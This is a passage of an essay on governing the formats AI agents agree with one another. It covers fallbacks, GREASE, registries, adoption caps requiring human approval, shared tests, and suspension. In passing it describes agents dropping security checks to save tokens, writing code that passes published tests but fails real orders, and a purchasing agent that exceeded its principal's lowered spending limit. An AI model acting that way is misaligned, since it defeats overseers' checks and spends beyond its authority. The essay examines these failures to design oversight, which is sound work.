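However, a fallback can hide faults. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) gives an example from the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into internet addresses. Some servers mishandled messages that used a mechanism for extending DNS, so software makers had their programs try again without it. This kept the affected sites reachable, but it also disabled the mechanism for those servers and gave their operators little reason to fix them. The industry eventually removed the workaround on a "flag day" in 2019, which took an enormous coordination effort and cut most users off from the few servers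 that were still incompatible.

The supplier's agent should therefore report every order that fails in the short format and arrives in English instead. The fallback needs the same security checks as the format, or it would allow downgrade attacks. A supplier could still undermine its promise by processing English orders last, so the promise would need to include a deadline for processing them.

### Meaningless values that keep a protocol flexible

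A fallback gives people an alternative to a protocol, but it doesn't stop the protocol from ossifying. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020, IETF RFC 8701) describes a way to prevent some ossification.

When a browser opens a TLS connection, it lists the options it supports, and the server is supposed to ignore any it doesn't recognise and pick one of the others. Benjamin compares a server that rejects unknown options to a joint that has rusted shut. Nobody notices the fault until someone introduces a new option, as happened with TLS 1.3's version number.

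Under GREASE, the browser adds a meaningless option to its list, usually one of sixteen numbers that the IETF has promised never to give a meaning. A correct server ignores the option, while a faulty one fails immediately, when its maker can still fix it easily. If a server selects the option, the browser must end the connection.

Some details are meant to stop people from hiding the fault. The reserved numbers are spread out to discourage programmers from writing a special rule for them. Benjamin also says that when a connection fails, a browser should not retry without the meaningless option, because the retry would succeed and nobody would find the mistake.

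GREASE has revealed faults in some TLS software, but in RFC 9170, Thomson and Pauly consider it unproven elsewhere. It tests only whether a program tolerates something new, and it doesn't suit protocols in which each side names just the highest version it supports. They think regularly adding real features works better. Email gains new header fields so often that every mail program has to cope with unfamiliar ones, so adding another rarely causes trouble. In SIP, a protocol for internet calls, many of the systems between callers don't ignore unknown fields, so new features take longer to reach users.

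The agents would have to change the restaurant format before they could use GREASE, because a program that expects exactly four values, as in "7, 12, 0600, 1", can't accept a fifth. The format would have to allow optional fields from the start, and the agents would have to include a meaningless one in each order.

A program that has learned to ignore unknown fields would also ignore an allergy note, so the format would need a way to mark fields that the receiver must either understand or refuse. Agents could test this too, by sending a practice order with a meaningless field marked this way and checking that the other side refuses it.

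### A public registry

The café can't object to a format it doesn't know about. A public registry could list each protocol document with its hash, expiry date, number of users and responsible party, along with any objections and the replies to them. Agora's hundred-agent demonstration had three shared databases where agents found and posted documents, so agents can evidently use something like this. Those databases were meant to spread protocols, though, and a registry meant to protect outsiders would have to collect more information.

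Moriondo suggested that agents write their documents like RFCs and keep them in shared storage, with required sections on what the agents want to do and what data they need to exchange. A section on who else the protocol affects would also be useful. Chromium similarly requires a public explanation, a draft specification and a place for discussion before a trial can start.

A registry could publish the number of users without their names, since companies might not want competitors to see whom they buy from. A more serious risk is that agents would trust a malicious document because it was listed. Reid and colleagues recommend that registries of agents' tools check their entries and be able to withdraw one quickly. This costs money and requires someone to run the registry.

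Registration would also do little if only well-behaved companies took part. A marketplace could give the others a reason to join by letting suppliers insist only on formats they had registered.

### A limit on growth without human approval

Chrome also limits how widely an experiment can spread. According to Google Chrome's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers*, the browser automatically turns a trial feature off for everyone if more than 0.5% of page loads use it. This is meant to stop the feature from becoming a de facto standard before the standards work is finished. In a Chromium developer discussion, *Changing the "fuse" threshold to allow short-term experimentation even by large sites?*, one participant argued that 0.5% was low enough that other browser makers wouldn't feel forced to copy an unproven design, and proposed averaging use over 14 days so that a few busy days wouldn't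 end a trial.

A limit on agents' protocols could be gentler. For example, once 50 organisations used a format, no others could adopt it until a person had approved it, but existing users could continue using it. A separate rule would cover harm to outsiders, so a supplier that wanted to stop accepting orders in English would need approval even if it were the format's only user.

Chrome's experience suggests that an organization that sets a limit may relax it for itself. Google raised the cap to 5% for a trial of its own advertising technology. *Increased Origin Trial Limits for Upcoming Privacy APIs* proposed a nominal limit of over 80% of page loads for some features, with regular reports and separate controls on actual use. There was a reasonable case for larger trials, since some effects are hard to measure in a small sample. But a large supplier would also have plausible arguments for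 an exception, so someone else should decide whether to grant it.

Users are also hard to count. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. A registry should therefore count verified organisations. It would also have to detect companies that split one protocol into many. Under Agora, a supplier could give each group of 40 customers a trivially different document, and no version would reach 50 users. The registry could prevent this by counting two documents as one protocol whenever a program written for one accepts messages written for the other.

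### Security minimums and shared tests

A security minimum is a list of protections that agents can't negotiate away, such as a signature on every order and a limit on its size. Ordinary software would check each new document against the list, so a persuasive message to the language model couldn't lower the minimum. This protects against downgrade attacks and agents that drop a protection to save a few tokens. TLS 1.3 did something similar by removing old, weak options.

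The minimum could shut out small restaurants whose agents can't sign orders, unless a marketplace offered to sign for them. It would also become outdated as attacks improved. Thomson and Pauly point out that replacing a weak cryptographic algorithm depends on being able to introduce a new one, so a protocol that has become too hard to change may be left with an unsafe minimum.

Conformance tests check whether different programs follow a protocol in the same way. Each test contains a message and the correct response. One test might send an order for 18 bags of coffee for 3 July and check that the supplier's program doesn't prepare 18 crates for 7 March. Others could leave out a signature, repeat an old order or include an unknown field.

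Shared tests save a lot of work. A thousand firms form 499,500 pairs, but each firm runs the tests only once per version of its program. Outsiders can also add cases that the agents didn't consider, which isn't possible when two agents choose their own test data. Moriondo wanted to go further and test the protocols that each agent writes in response to a set of standard requests.

An agent might write a program that passes the published tests but fails on real orders, so some tests should stay secret. Even secret tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so a format with no field for allergies could pass all of them.

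### Someone who can suspend a protocol

Reid and colleagues want every agent linked to a named owner who answers for its behaviour, partly because nobody can punish an AI system. A shared protocol needs an owner for the same reason. Experiments with teams of agents suggest that putting someone in charge can also prevent some failures.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. In one task, they had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating enough patients to catch 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. When the agents ran on Mythos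 Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents.

The second task was a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. The gap for Mythos Preview on this task was only 3 points, the smallest of any model. A developer therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from how well its model did alone, or even from how the team did on another task.

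The researchers then tried several ways to improve the teams. One was a safety lead, a coder with the authority to fix any file. Another was a safety document, in which the manager stated the safety goals before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
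| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Document and lead together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document each helped in some cases, but only the combination was reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't fix the problem either.

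Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix problems they found. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender, where the effect could be due to chance. The document seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious.

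All of the agents were Claude models working towards a shared goal, and none was negotiating a protocol. The safety lead could also edit everyone's code, which no company would let a competitor's agent do. The closest equivalent between companies is probably a responsible party that can suspend the protocol.

A suspension must reach agents that are already working. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. Its principal noticed a mistake and cut the limit to $10,000, but the agent had checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation and agreed to a price above the new limit. Likewise, agents that checked the registry once a day could keep using a suspended protocol for up to a day, and agents that never checked it would keep using the protocol indefinitely.

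Suspending a widely used protocol could do more damage than the fault, so the responsible party should be able to suspend just one version or one company's program. Orders should move to the fallback during the suspension.

### A delivery protocol from two firms to a thousand

In Agora's demonstration, a restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver. Suppose a real restaurant and delivery service do this through a city's food marketplace that has adopted all of these safeguards. The numbers are invented, except for the two cents that an exchange in English cost in Agora's weather test.

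The two agents agree on a short request that contains a pickup time, an address, the number of bags and a digit showing whether the courier may leave the food outside. Their first draft has no signature, so each firm's software won't install it until they add one. They run the marketplace's tests and find that the courier's program drops "Flat 3" from an address, so the courier's agent fixes the program. The final document names a manager at each firm, leaves room for extra fields and expires after 24 weeks. Nobody has to approve it, because only two firms use it and both still accept requests in English.

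By week ten, the registry lists 12 users. Every request includes a meaningless field, so when a new courier joins with a program that can't handle unknown fields, its first request fails. The request goes through in English instead, the failure appears in a report, and the courier's agent fixes the program that day.

The number of participating firms reaches 50 in week 18. The marketplace stops new firms from joining for two weeks and asks for comments. A deaf customer explains that couriers ring the bell and leave, and that the format doesn't let customers request a text message. The reviewer approves wider use on condition that the next version includes a field for instructions, which a courier's program must either understand or refuse. The marketplace also takes over responsibility from the two managers, who can hardly answer for 50 firms.

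When the first version expires in week 24, most firms switch easily because their programs already handle new fields. A few couriers haven't updated theirs, so they refuse requests that include instructions and receive them in English instead.

Once 600 firms are using the format, a fault appears that the tests missed. One large courier's program accepts the same signed request twice, and pranksters use this to send drivers for meals that have already been collected. The marketplace suspends the format for that courier alone. Its 4,000 daily requests move to English, which costs about $80 a day until the program passes a new test for repeated requests.

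By the time a thousand firms use the format, the largest courier wants to stop accepting English. This would cut off restaurants that haven't adopted the format, so a human reviewer has to decide. The reviewer refuses, and the courier continues to accept English.

All of this depends on the marketplace, because if the firms had exchanged requests directly, the deaf customer wouldn't have known there was anything to comment on.

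### What each side would still object to

Supporters of agent freedom would say that these safeguards bring back the committee. Marro and colleagues designed Agora to work without a central authority, but a marketplace that runs the registry, counts the users and appoints the reviewer is a central authority. An established courier could also use the comment period to delay a format that would help its smaller rivals.

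Opponents of these rules could reasonably ask why only agents should face them. Anthropic and Google released MCP and A2A without asking an outside reviewer, and both have far more than 50 users. The approval limit could apply to every new protocol, but many human developers would then object too.

Supporters of human control would say that the reviewer arrives too late. Once 50 firms depend on a format, refusing it causes immediate trouble, while the harm from approving it may fall on people who never find out why their delivery went wrong. They would also worry about the reviewers themselves. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers come to trust automated systems too much, that repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and that they may eventually lose the skills they need to judge.

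Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and secretly adding cases with known faults to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted faults when they had plenty of time but only 9 on an ordinary day, the marketplace would know they had too much to do. It could then hire more reviewers or make the agents wait.

A review can also be a formality in a way that planted faults would not expose. A reviewer might notice that a format leaves out deaf customers but approve it anyway because 50 firms already use it.
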